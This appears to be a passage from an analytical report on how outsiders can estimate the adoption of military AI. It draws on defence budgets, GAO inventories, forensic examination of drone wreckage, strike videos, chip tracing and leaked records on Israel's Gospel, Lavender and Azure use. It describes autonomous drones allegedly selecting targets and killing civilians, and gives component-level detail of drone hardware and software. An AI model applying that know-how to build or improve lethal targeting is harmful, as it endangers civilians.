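| All of that, plus every autonomous or remotely operated system | 112.5 | 27.3 |

The low figure leaves out Maven because the Pentagon combined it with another programme, and the computing centres because they could run many kinds of software. The high figure probably counts some AI twice and includes drones that people steer throughout the flight. It is still not an upper limit, since it omits AI in crewed aircraft and any secret project outside these categories.

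The right-hand column matters because the Pentagon assumed Congress would pass a new reconciliation law providing $350 billion for defence. By early September 2026, Congress had not passed even the ordinary authorisation and appropriations acts for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

Analysts can narrow the range by estimating how much of a platform's cost is AI:

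AI spending = L + s × P

Analysts can estimate AI spending by adding the money for AI alone to the AI share of the cost of platforms that contain it. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* breaks down the fiscal 2026 request. About $12.0 billion was for air, sea, underwater and ground vehicles, which leaves $1.4 billion for everything else. If all of that $1.4 billion paid for autonomy, the total lies between $1.4 billion, counting none of the vehicle money, and $13.4 billion, counting all of it. If software and its sensors make up 10% to 20% of a vehicle's cost, the range shrinks to between $2.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Those percentages are guesses, but justification books for larger programmes often break costs down by component, so an analyst can replace them with evidence.

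Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the budget justification documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The results show how widely the subject is scattered across the budget but not how much money goes to it, because a document may mention autonomy once when almost none of the funding it covers is for autonomy.

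### Why the Pentagon cannot count its own AI

In 2021 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center gave Congress a first inventory of the department's AI work. GAO confirmed its total of 685 in two reports in early 2022, describing the entries as projects in February and, more precisely, as "project and line item accounts" that included AI-related activities in March. Because one account can cover several projects and a project can draw on several accounts, the total doesn't show how many AI systems the department has.

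The inventory omitted classified work and anything paid for from operating funds, partly because officials had not converted those budget documents into a searchable format. They could not estimate how many projects they had missed. They also could not say how much the 685 projects cost, because AI is usually one part of a programme and the budget doesn't list its cost separately.

GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent way of defining or tracking AI. The Joint AI Center sorted projects into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but GAO left the definitions out of its public report because the Pentagon considered them sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the count of 685 projects. The annual budget submission for information technology, an older reporting system, had captured only 135 of them. Its rules exempt software embedded in weapons.

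The inventory left out the operating account, where the cost of running finished software tends to appear, so research projects were bound to dominate. GAO noted that 88% of the projects came from research documents and took this as consistent with officials' view that most military AI was still in development, but the omission makes the figure weaker support for that view than it seems.

The Pentagon has since fixed some of this. It adopted common AI terminology in September 2023, and by 2025 GAO had closed six of its seven recommendations. The seventh, on who is responsible for what, was still open in August 2025, when the Pentagon reorganised its AI office again. GAO's updates record plans and definitions but no new figure to replace the earlier count of 685. GAO's broader review of government AI inventories covered 23 civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department because GAO had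 recently reported on it.

Even with better definitions, budget searches will miss some military AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that a vendor drives. If a supplier adds AI to a product the army already uses, officials may never have requested money for AI.

### States that publish little

China announces one main defence figure each year. For 2025 it was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion. In a 2019 white paper, the government divided its 2017 budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with 41% going to equipment. If that share still holds, equipment gets about $100 billion a year, an upper limit too high to help analysts estimate AI spending. Foreign estimates of China's total spending are also well above the official figure, partly because it leaves out some military costs.

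Russia published a total of about 13.5 trillion roubles for national defence in 2025 but kept much of the detail secret. An analyst can estimate secret spending by subtraction. If a budget law sets total spending at 40 trillion roubles and the open lines add up to 28 trillion, the remaining 12 trillion, or 30%, is classified. The classified share of recent Russian budgets has been close to that. This method is good for detecting a rise in secret spending, but that spending also pays for shells, missiles and much else. Suppose the classified share would rise in 70% of wartime years if Russia were buying a new AI weapon and in 65% if it were not. A rise would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.08, and an analyst who had put the probability of such a purchase at 20% should raise it only to 21%.

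Open civilian budgets can be more revealing than defence budgets. Russia publishes the funding for its national project to develop a civilian drone industry, and the factories and engineers the project supports could also serve the army. This funding is evidence of industrial capacity rather than of any particular weapon.

Parliaments are another source. A committee of the German parliament votes separately on large defence purchases, and press reports of those votes usually name the system. Israel's parliament examines the detailed defence budget in a closed committee, so outsiders learn less. Written answers, audit reports and hearings can matter more than the budget, because legislators can ask about what the published tables omit. The Pentagon's count of 685 AI projects exists only because Congress ordered it. Russian and Chinese legislators rarely obtain comparable information in public,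 so finding nothing in their records is very weak evidence that a programme does not exist.

### What stage of adoption a budget can support

A budget request is strong evidence of interest, because officials gave up something else for it. A research line that Congress has funded is good evidence that someone is developing the technology. Evidence of purchase should include a quantity and preferably a matching contract. The fiscal 2027 table, for example, lists 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army at $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each. The drone group's $53.6 billion has no quantity listed, although officials plan to spend $16.9 billion of it on unmanned systems and the industry that makes them.

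A programme's budget account can also make it look less advanced than it is. All the Drone Dominance money is in a research line for prototypes, yet it would buy equipment, lease sites and train operators.

Justification books sometimes describe tests, but the officials who write them are seeking funding and have a reason to present the results favourably. Evidence that a system has been fielded is more likely to appear in the operating account, as spending on spare parts, operator training or technical support for a named system, because armies seldom budget to maintain equipment their units do not have. A request to replace weapons fired in a war is evidence that troops used them, but does not show that they used the weapons' AI functions.

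A budget request may not lead to a fielded system. Congress may cut the money. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less than the Pentagon requested for selected weapons. Engineers may fail to make the system work, or units may not adopt it. GAO warned that the Pentagon may shelve technology that works in its laboratories because the offices that buy weapons often want it developed further than the laboratories will fund. If Congress funds a request with probability 0.8, the software then works with probability 0.6 and units then adopt it with probability 0.6, the request has about a 29% chance of leading to a fielded system.

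The US Air Force's Artuu shows the gap between a working demonstration and a fielded system. In December 2020, after 35 days of development, this AI controlled systems aboard a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and searched for enemy launchers during a simulated strike. Air Force officials told GAO that it would need much more training before it could operate in the real world.

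## Examining wreckage and other evidence from the battlefield

A drone that crashes without exploding may leave its software behind as well as its processor and camera. The people who collect the wreckage usually belong to one side of the war. Software is also much harder to identify than hardware. Lee's *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find* reports that UN investigators recognised a Chinese Blue Arrow missile from photographs of debris after an attack near Tripoli. The photographs could not have shown whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

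### The order of an examination

Investigators begin by establishing where the object came from. They record the place and time, photograph the wreck before anyone moves it, copy the serial numbers and list everyone who handles it afterwards. Forgery is possible, but mix-ups are probably more common. Russia often sends drones in groups, so parts of several can land in one street. Ukraine also brings many down with other drones, so the remains of an interceptor and its target can fall together. In late June 2026, for example, Ukrainian units used General Cherry interceptors against cheap Russian Molniya attack drones that carried AI components, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). A suspicious part may even be Ukraine's own. Firms such as Helsing use the same Nvidia computers as Russia does, according to Calibre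 Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025), and Ukraine has received Helsing's drones.

The investigators then identify the processor and camera. The Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots, attracts the most attention because it can run a neural network on live video. A drone with one could run AI, but it may use the AI only to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals, by comparing the ground below with stored images. CSIS found that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, so engineers have a reason to install one even if a person picks every target.

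Computers and cameras found in a drone may serve purposes other than AI. Since early 2025, versions of Russia's Geran-2, its copy of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, have carried a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, with two mobile-phone modems. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes the set as a telemetry unit, which reports on the drone's flight. Another Geran-2 has a camera in its nose so that an operator can steer it by hand, Ukrainian intelligence said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026). That camera model has built-in computer vision, so a drone with AI-capable parts may still have a pilot.

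Next, the investigators look for control antennas, modems and SIM cards, and for empty sockets, because a crash can tear an antenna off. They can disregard satellite navigation antennas, which only receive. A drone with no control link flies without a pilot, but it does not necessarily use AI. The earliest Gerans, for example, followed preset routes to fixed coordinates. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable through which the pilot sees and steers, so investigators can also check the wreck for a cable spool.

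Radio records come from units that listen for drones. A Ukrainian who works with drones told the Pulitzer Center that a listener can find a drone by tuning a receiver to its frequency, but that this doesn't work against fibre-optic models. Radio silence may therefore mean that the drone used a cable or followed a preset route, or that the receiver was on the wrong frequency. Signals from a drone on a mobile-phone network, which Russia has used for the Geran, are also hard to pick out among ordinary phones. Radio silence and a missing antenna are nearly the same evidence, since a drone with no transmitter is silent, so an analyst should count them once.

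The computer's storage is usually the most informative part, if the maker has not encrypted it. Investigators copy the contents before they switch anything on. They may find photographs of terrain, a trained neural network, a list of the objects it recognises, and the program that connects the network to the steering. Terrain photographs suggest navigation by image matching, which cruise missiles have used since the 1980s. The list of objects can mislead. The public version of YOLOv5, a popular free program for finding objects in images, comes with 80 everyday categories that include "person", "car" and "truck", so these words may be there only because nobody deleted them. A category outside the public list means somebody deliberately trained the network to recognise it.

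Software found in a wrecked drone might only draw a box around an object for a pilot to approve. If the code is unclear, investigators can put the computer on a test bench, play it video of possible targets and record whether it sends steering commands without anyone's input. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that even examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can do.

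Finally, investigators compare the wreck with others, ideally from different places and months. Ten wrecks with the same layout probably come from a production design rather than a prototype or one workshop's modification. However, all ten may come from one test batch, or the same few analysts may have examined them all and looked for what they found in the first.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Almost none of this evidence was public in the most famous case. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, published its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*. One paragraph, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concerns a Turkish-supported offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, which the UN-backed government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020. According to the panel, combat drones "or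 the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that dives onto its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

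Al-Monitor (2021) wrote that the attack, if confirmed, would be the battlefield debut of "killer robots", but the panel's wording is ambiguous. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or ordinary piloted drones attacked the convoys. The phrase "without requiring" describes what the weapon could do, and an operator might have had a connection anyway. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone on their own. Howitzers and rocket launchers were used in the same fighting, so any death is hard to attribute to one weapon.

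The technical evidence for autonomy is thin. UNIDIR found "scant technical detail" in the panel's report. The French site Theatrum Belli, in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, objected that the panel had worked mostly from a distance, and that nobody could establish autonomy without radio intercepts. The panel's account partly supports this objection. Pandemic restrictions limited its travel, and it reached Libya in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began. The liaison officer for Haftar's army did not answer its letters, so the panel had little help from the side the drones attacked.

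The panel said it had relied on corroborated evidence and applied the highest standard of proof it could achieve. That may well be true of its findings on the embargo, its main subject. Supplying a Kargu-2 to Libya broke the embargo regardless of how the drone operated, so the panel had to prove that the drone was there but not that it chose its own targets.

Specialists read the paragraph differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had done so.

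Türkiye denied the UN panel's account. İsmail Demir, then the head of defence procurement, said the country had the technology for autonomous attacks but never engaged a target it had not fully identified, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said the operator who presses the button can cancel the attack at any time before it happens, The EurAsian Times reported. Like most denials, these are weak evidence. Demir also vouched for the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, whereas the panel described an offensive by Libyan forces. STM advertises onboard machine learning that responds to fixed and moving targets, including people, but that is a sales claim.

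Analysts have a harder time telling which mode a drone was in, because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as Kallenborn put it. UNIDIR made the same point about observers on the ground. This seems right for a weapon with both modes, and it applies to wreckage too, because the radio link is on board in either case. Only a log from the drone's computer or a recording of its signals could show which mode the crew used. This is less of a problem for a drone that never had a link, since nobody could have steered it.

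The Libyan report is therefore decent evidence that Kargu-2s reached the war and had an autonomous mode. Whether anyone switched it on remains unknown.

### The V2U and the Geran-2

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about three kilograms, and said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets using AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency was more cautious on its own weapons portal, War&Sanctions, where it listed "automatic targeting possible", according to SMG Conferences.

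The wreckage supported the more cautious account of the V2U's autonomy. It contained a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, and the agency assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of terrain. But the drone also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let a pilot fly it remotely. Calibre Defence considered the navigation the most interesting part, because outsiders did not know which targets the drones had been trained to attack. It thought software could easily recognise armoured vehicles but would struggle with the civilian cars that soldiers use near the front.

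In a report from 24 May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who writes as "Flash", said seven V2U drones had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the marketplace. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study (Bondar, 2026), treats a similar account as evidence that the group left its planned mission and chose its own targets. That is possible, but outsiders cannot know what the planned mission was. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so pilots might have steered the attack.

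Later wrecks are better evidence. Bondar reports that V2Us from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. Without a pilot, they must have attacked either a preset point or something their software chose. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5. Bondar writes that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion without classifying them, which is odd because YOLOv5 sorts objects into labelled classes. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that level of confidence seems about right. She also suggests that the drones recognise one another by patterns painted on their wings, but marks this as an inference.

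The Geran-2 variant of 2025 had a similar computer, but the rest of the drone suggests a different use. Ukrainian forces shot one down in the Sumy region in June. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) lists an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin computer, and a radio modem with equipment to transmit video, telemetry or commands for a group of drones. *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* (Litnarovych) reports that the agency's experts believed the computer allowed target recognition and automatic guidance at the end of the flight, but could not confirm that AI changed the drone's route in response to air defences. Tom's Hardware reported a much bolder claim by a Ukrainian general, Klochkov, that the drone identified targets on its own. He also listed the radio modem among its parts.

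Russia's later changes to the Geran also point towards human pilots. From the summer of 2025 it fitted Gerans with radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, and by early 2026 every series had them, according to *From Shahed to Geran*. An operator could then watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. Because the Geran gained a link to an operator while the V2U lost its own, the same Nvidia computer probably did different work in each.

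### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, who said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

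The analysts' first clue that the drones might use AI was that they carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. An ordinary drone on a preset route would also lack such an antenna, but it would have less use for a camera.

They also cited radio silence. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The silence adds little to the evidence from the missing antennas, but it makes it less likely that the drone had lost an antenna or carried a hidden modem.

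Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. Kateryna Bondar told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It may be the best proof of Russia's intentions, but it is weaker evidence of who picked the target, because the same module can handle navigation or guide the drone to a target that a pilot has selected.

The drone's memory was not encrypted, so investigators could read it. They found pictures of terrain, which the drone could compare with landmarks to stay on course. The pictures are evidence that the drone used AI to navigate, but they do not show how its target was chosen.

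The officials also found code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the most important finding because propane tanks are not among YOLOv5's 80 public categories. If the officials read the code correctly, somebody trained the software to recognise them.

The crash itself confirms little. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, so it never hit the kind of target the code described.

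All of this evidence came from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, which had not exploded. The Times photographed the modules inside them, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Kramer writes that the readable memory came from "the Zaporizhzhia attack". That could mean another drone in the group, although Meduza takes it to mean the one that struck the city. No outsider has published the code.

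Ukraine has a reason to present the case strongly because it wants foreign governments to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia. It is not campaigning against the technology itself, and Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine was also testing autonomous targeting. The finding also fits earlier ones. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said he had previously seen that arrangement only in the V2U. TechRadar added that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in that wreck.

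If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station and the drone's software selected what to hit there. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". It would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, because no person chose the specific target.

### Working the Zaporizhzhia case in numbers

There are three hypotheses about the drone's use of AI. The drone might have had no AI targeting and followed a preset route or a pilot's commands. It might have used AI only to navigate, or to home on a target that a person had chosen. Or AI might have chosen the final target. The table applies Bayes' rule to illustrative priors and likelihoods, which are assumed rather than measured.

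| | No AI targeting | AI only for navigation or homing | AI chose the final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of finding the Nvidia chip | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of no antenna and radio silence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of finding target code | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the chip | 8% | 67% | 25% |
| After the chip and silence | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| After all three | 0.3% | 20% | 80% |

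For the chip, the three products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which add up to 0.36. Finding the chip raises the probability that AI chose the target from 10% to only 25% (0.09 / 0.36), because the chip is almost as common in drones that use AI for something else. It lowers the probability that the drone had no AI targeting from 60% to about 8% (0.03 / 0.36).

The calculation treats the three findings as independent, which they are not. Target code needs a computer to run on, for example, so anyone who finds the code should also expect the chip. This matters less than it might seem, since leaving the chip out altogether lowers the result only from 80% to 74%. Other assumptions matter more:

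| What the analyst changes | Probability that AI chose the final target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Silence is four times as likely (0.4) if AI only navigates or homes | 50% |
| Priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% |
| Both of these changes | 28% |
| Silence at 0.4, but target code at 0.1, if AI only navigates or homes | 83% |

A drone that uses stored pictures to reach a fixed point needs no radio, which is a good reason to raise the chance of radio silence. There is also some support for the other priors. Bondar says that every mass-produced Molniya already has basic AI to home on a target the operator has locked onto, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that another Russian homing drone, the Tyuvik, had entered serial production.

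The evidence in the last row could raise the probability well above 28%. The ordinary Molniya's homing follows contrast and movement and does not classify objects, so a drone with only that system would have little use for code about propane tanks. If such code is rare in drones that only navigate or home, the probability returns to about 80%, even with the higher chance of silence. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the target code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Having an independent laboratory examine a copy of the memory would do more to settle the case than finding many more Nvidia chips.

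The same figures lead to a different result for the Geran-2 with the radio modem. The probability of finding a link is one minus the probability of finding none, which gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. Given both the chip and the modem, the probability that AI chose the target falls to 13%, and the probability that it only navigated or homed rises to 79%.

### What strike videos can show

A video can rule out some explanations. If a drone turns to follow a moving lorry, it was not flying to fixed coordinates. If the picture comes from the drone's own camera, the drone probably had a link to the ground, although the link might have carried only images. It is much harder to tell from the flight path whether a person or a program was steering.

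ZALA Aero, the maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone. The footage raised the question of whether software had steered the final approach. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the path looked more like a human operator's. Yet a Lancet operator has said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which takes over at the end of the flight. Bondar traced the name to software in ZALA's civilian drones. Either account could be true of a given flight, and in both a person chooses the target. The same is true of the description by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP (2024), which says the Lancet can track a target and attack on command.

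The videos are also a selected sample. Armed forces and manufacturers publish hits and leave out failed flights, which makes the software look more reliable than it is. A box around a target may show what the drone detected, or an editor may have added it. A drone without a communications link can't transmit video, so the most autonomous weapons should produce the least footage from their own cameras. Published strike videos will therefore make drones with human pilots look more dominant than they are.

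### Tracing the chips

Nvidia says that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, that resellers offer it widely, and that the company cannot track each device after the first sale. Semafor described the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone as available through resale markets. Analysts usually cannot trace a device past a reseller, but they can still learn something from its markings.

A component's production date gives the earliest possible date for the weapon. On 12 August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin computer with markings that dated it to March 2025. Russia was therefore still obtaining these computers long after Western governments restricted exports. The date does not show when Russia first used the missile or what the software did.

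Analysts can also trace the route by which parts reach Russia. UNITED24 Media lists a Russian company, Khimevraziya, and two Chinese ones as suppliers of V2U parts. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The supply route can differ from the brand's country of origin, because an American chip can reach Russia through a Chinese dealer. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American firms had made 57% of the processors, while Chinese brands accounted for less than 9% of all the parts.

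Serial numbers could also help investigators check whether a wreck is authentic. If a module from a supposedly Russian wreck had first gone to a Ukrainian drone maker, they would have to consider a mix-up or a fake. If modules from several wrecks came from one shipment, a single workshop or test programme probably built all the drones. Even then, the buyer may not have been the Russian state, since volunteers designed the first Molniya drones in garages before the government paid for mass production.

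The chip will also become weaker evidence as it becomes more common. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars, and engineers may start fitting it to drones that have no AI targeting, perhaps to process video for a pilot. If 30% of such drones had one, rather than the 5% in the calculation, finding a chip would raise the probability that AI chose the target to 18% instead of 25%.

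## Detecting targeting and planning software that leaves no wreckage

Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia attack could read a drone's memory, but they would have had nothing similar to examine if software had proposed the target to an officer and a crew had then dropped an ordinary bomb. The crater looks the same whether an analyst spent a month studying the building or a program suggested it that morning. The software runs on ordinary servers, and Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI systems have no distinctive hardware or software components, so even a photograph of the server room would probably reveal little. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, made the same point to Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield*, contrasting such systems with ammunition, which people can see.

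On 2 February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The public learned that algorithms had helped narrow down those targets only because Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg later that month. Armed forces have also used Palantir's Maven Smart System in Iran, Ukraine and Yemen, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). For almost every strike in those wars, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the target.

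### Ranking the sources

The table ranks the remaining sources by how well they can show that an army uses AI in targeting.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | What commanders ordered or allowed | Units may not follow the rules |
| Suppliers' usage and billing records | Which service a customer used, when and how much | The purpose is usually missing |
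| Several insiders | How officers worked with the software | Motives, memory and shared stories |
| Officers' talks and unit publications | That a system exists and what it is for | Boasting |
| Contract disputes | What a customer wants to be free to do, and how far it depends on a supplier | Both sides are bargaining |
| Changes in the number or kind of targets | That something in the campaign changed | Many other possible causes |

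How strong a document is as evidence depends on what kind of document it is. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, Kingsley (2024) drew on dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. An order shows what an officer was allowed to do at a given hour more reliably than anyone's memory does. A supplier's sales pitch can be just as genuine but show much less. *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* (Poulson) reported that a contractor had left slides from Pentagon training courses where Google could index them. In a presentation from October 2023, a Microsoft specialist suggested using OpenAI's image generator to make pictures for training battle-management systems. The Pentagon confirmed that the leaked material came from its courses, but Microsoft called the slide an example of potential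 uses. The slide is weaker evidence than the Chinese tenders for similar software, because a tender at least shows that the military wanted the product.

Billing records rank high as evidence because computers produce them routinely, before anyone knows that the software's use will become controversial. They can't show how long an officer considered a recommendation before approving it, which is the main point in dispute in Gaza. Insiders are the best source on that.

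### Gospel and Lavender: the claims and the replies

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes several digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" is meant to show when a target is in a particular place.

The Gospel was already publicly known when the war began in October 2023. In a June 2023 interview, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that AI had helped a new targeting unit generate 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with 50 a year previously. On 2 November 2023, the Israeli military announced that the Gospel produced recommendations for a human researcher, with the aim that the system and the researcher would agree completely. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023) noted that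 international media had largely missed this announcement.

Israel had not disclosed how its officers used the recommendations. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published four weeks later, relied on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One former officer said that the emphasis was on quantity and that a person checked each target but did not need to spend long on it.

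Lavender became public in April 2024, when *'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), also for +972, reported interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Commanders set the score above which a person became a potential target. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names and found 90% of them correct, the army let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

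Some of the article's best-known numbers are better supported than others. Four of the six officers said that 37,000 people were marked. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was a peak and that the total changed with the threshold. The "20 seconds" spent on each target comes from one officer's account of their own routine. The 90% accuracy rate implies about 3,700 errors among 37,000 names, but the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold would also have added weaker matches that the sample might not have covered.

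The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) acknowledged that analysts use both tools. It said that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that an analyst must independently examine each suggestion before an authorised officer approves it.

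| Question | Officers' accounts | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Do both tools exist, and do analysts use them? | Yes | Yes |
| What does the Gospel do? | Recommends buildings to attack | Suggests physical objects for an analyst to research |
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people by their likeness to known militants | A database that organises existing intelligence |
| Was a listing in Lavender enough to make someone a target? | Yes, at least in some units early in the war | No, the rules forbid it |
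| How long did the human check last? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure given |

The two sides agree that the tools exist, that officers use them, and that a person takes part before a strike. They disagree about how much that person decides, and so about whether the person's role amounts to human control or to what the State of Palestine calls "nominal human input".

Kingsley's investigation is useful because it reports how many people made each claim. Sixteen soldiers and officials said the military kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. Six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information. At least eight said some units checked more than others, and three said some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation that a man was a militant. Other officers said they confirmed that someone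 was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. This is good evidence that some units relied on the list alone, but much weaker evidence that the whole army did, which Abraham's article comes closer to claiming.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, plausibly reconciles the accounts by suggesting that the military describes how the tools and procedure were meant to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. Other specialists are less persuaded by the press reports. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) argues that the talk of "mass assassinations" rests partly on misunderstandings of how armed forces work.

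### What Microsoft's records added

Leaked commercial records later showed that Israel's use of AI went beyond the tools it had built itself. Using files from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the army's monthly use of AI services on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform rose sevenfold in October 2023 from the month before. By March 2024 it was 64 times the pre-war level. The Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) put the March increase at nearly 200 times.

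The two figures probably use different baselines or count different services. Both measure growth from a small base, since the army only began buying OpenAI's GPT-4 in August 2023. A customer that goes from 10 requests a month to 640 has the same 64-fold rise as one that goes from 10,000 to 640,000. Other measures grew far less. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and its use of server capacity rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

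The breakdown by service is more useful than the multiples. Translation made up about half of the army's average monthly AI consumption in the war's first year, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The army also used speech-to-text and document analysis. This mix suggests that it was processing large amounts of text and speech. About a third of the services it bought were for systems isolated from the internet, which makes intelligence or combat use more likely than office work but doesn't prove it.

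The buyers' names are only weak evidence of how they used the software. The buyers included Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, and the Military Advocate General's Corps, which contains the army's prosecutors. An analyst who assumed that every military customer used the software to find targets would be wrong about the prosecutors, and perhaps about Ofek too.

The link between the services and targeting came from an insider. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that analysts could check the results against the military's own targeting systems. Another said he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. So a commercial translation service can affect who is attacked even though it proposes no targets.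 The records don't directly show how the Gospel or Lavender works. Khlaaf and colleagues note that neither is a general-purpose model like GPT-4.

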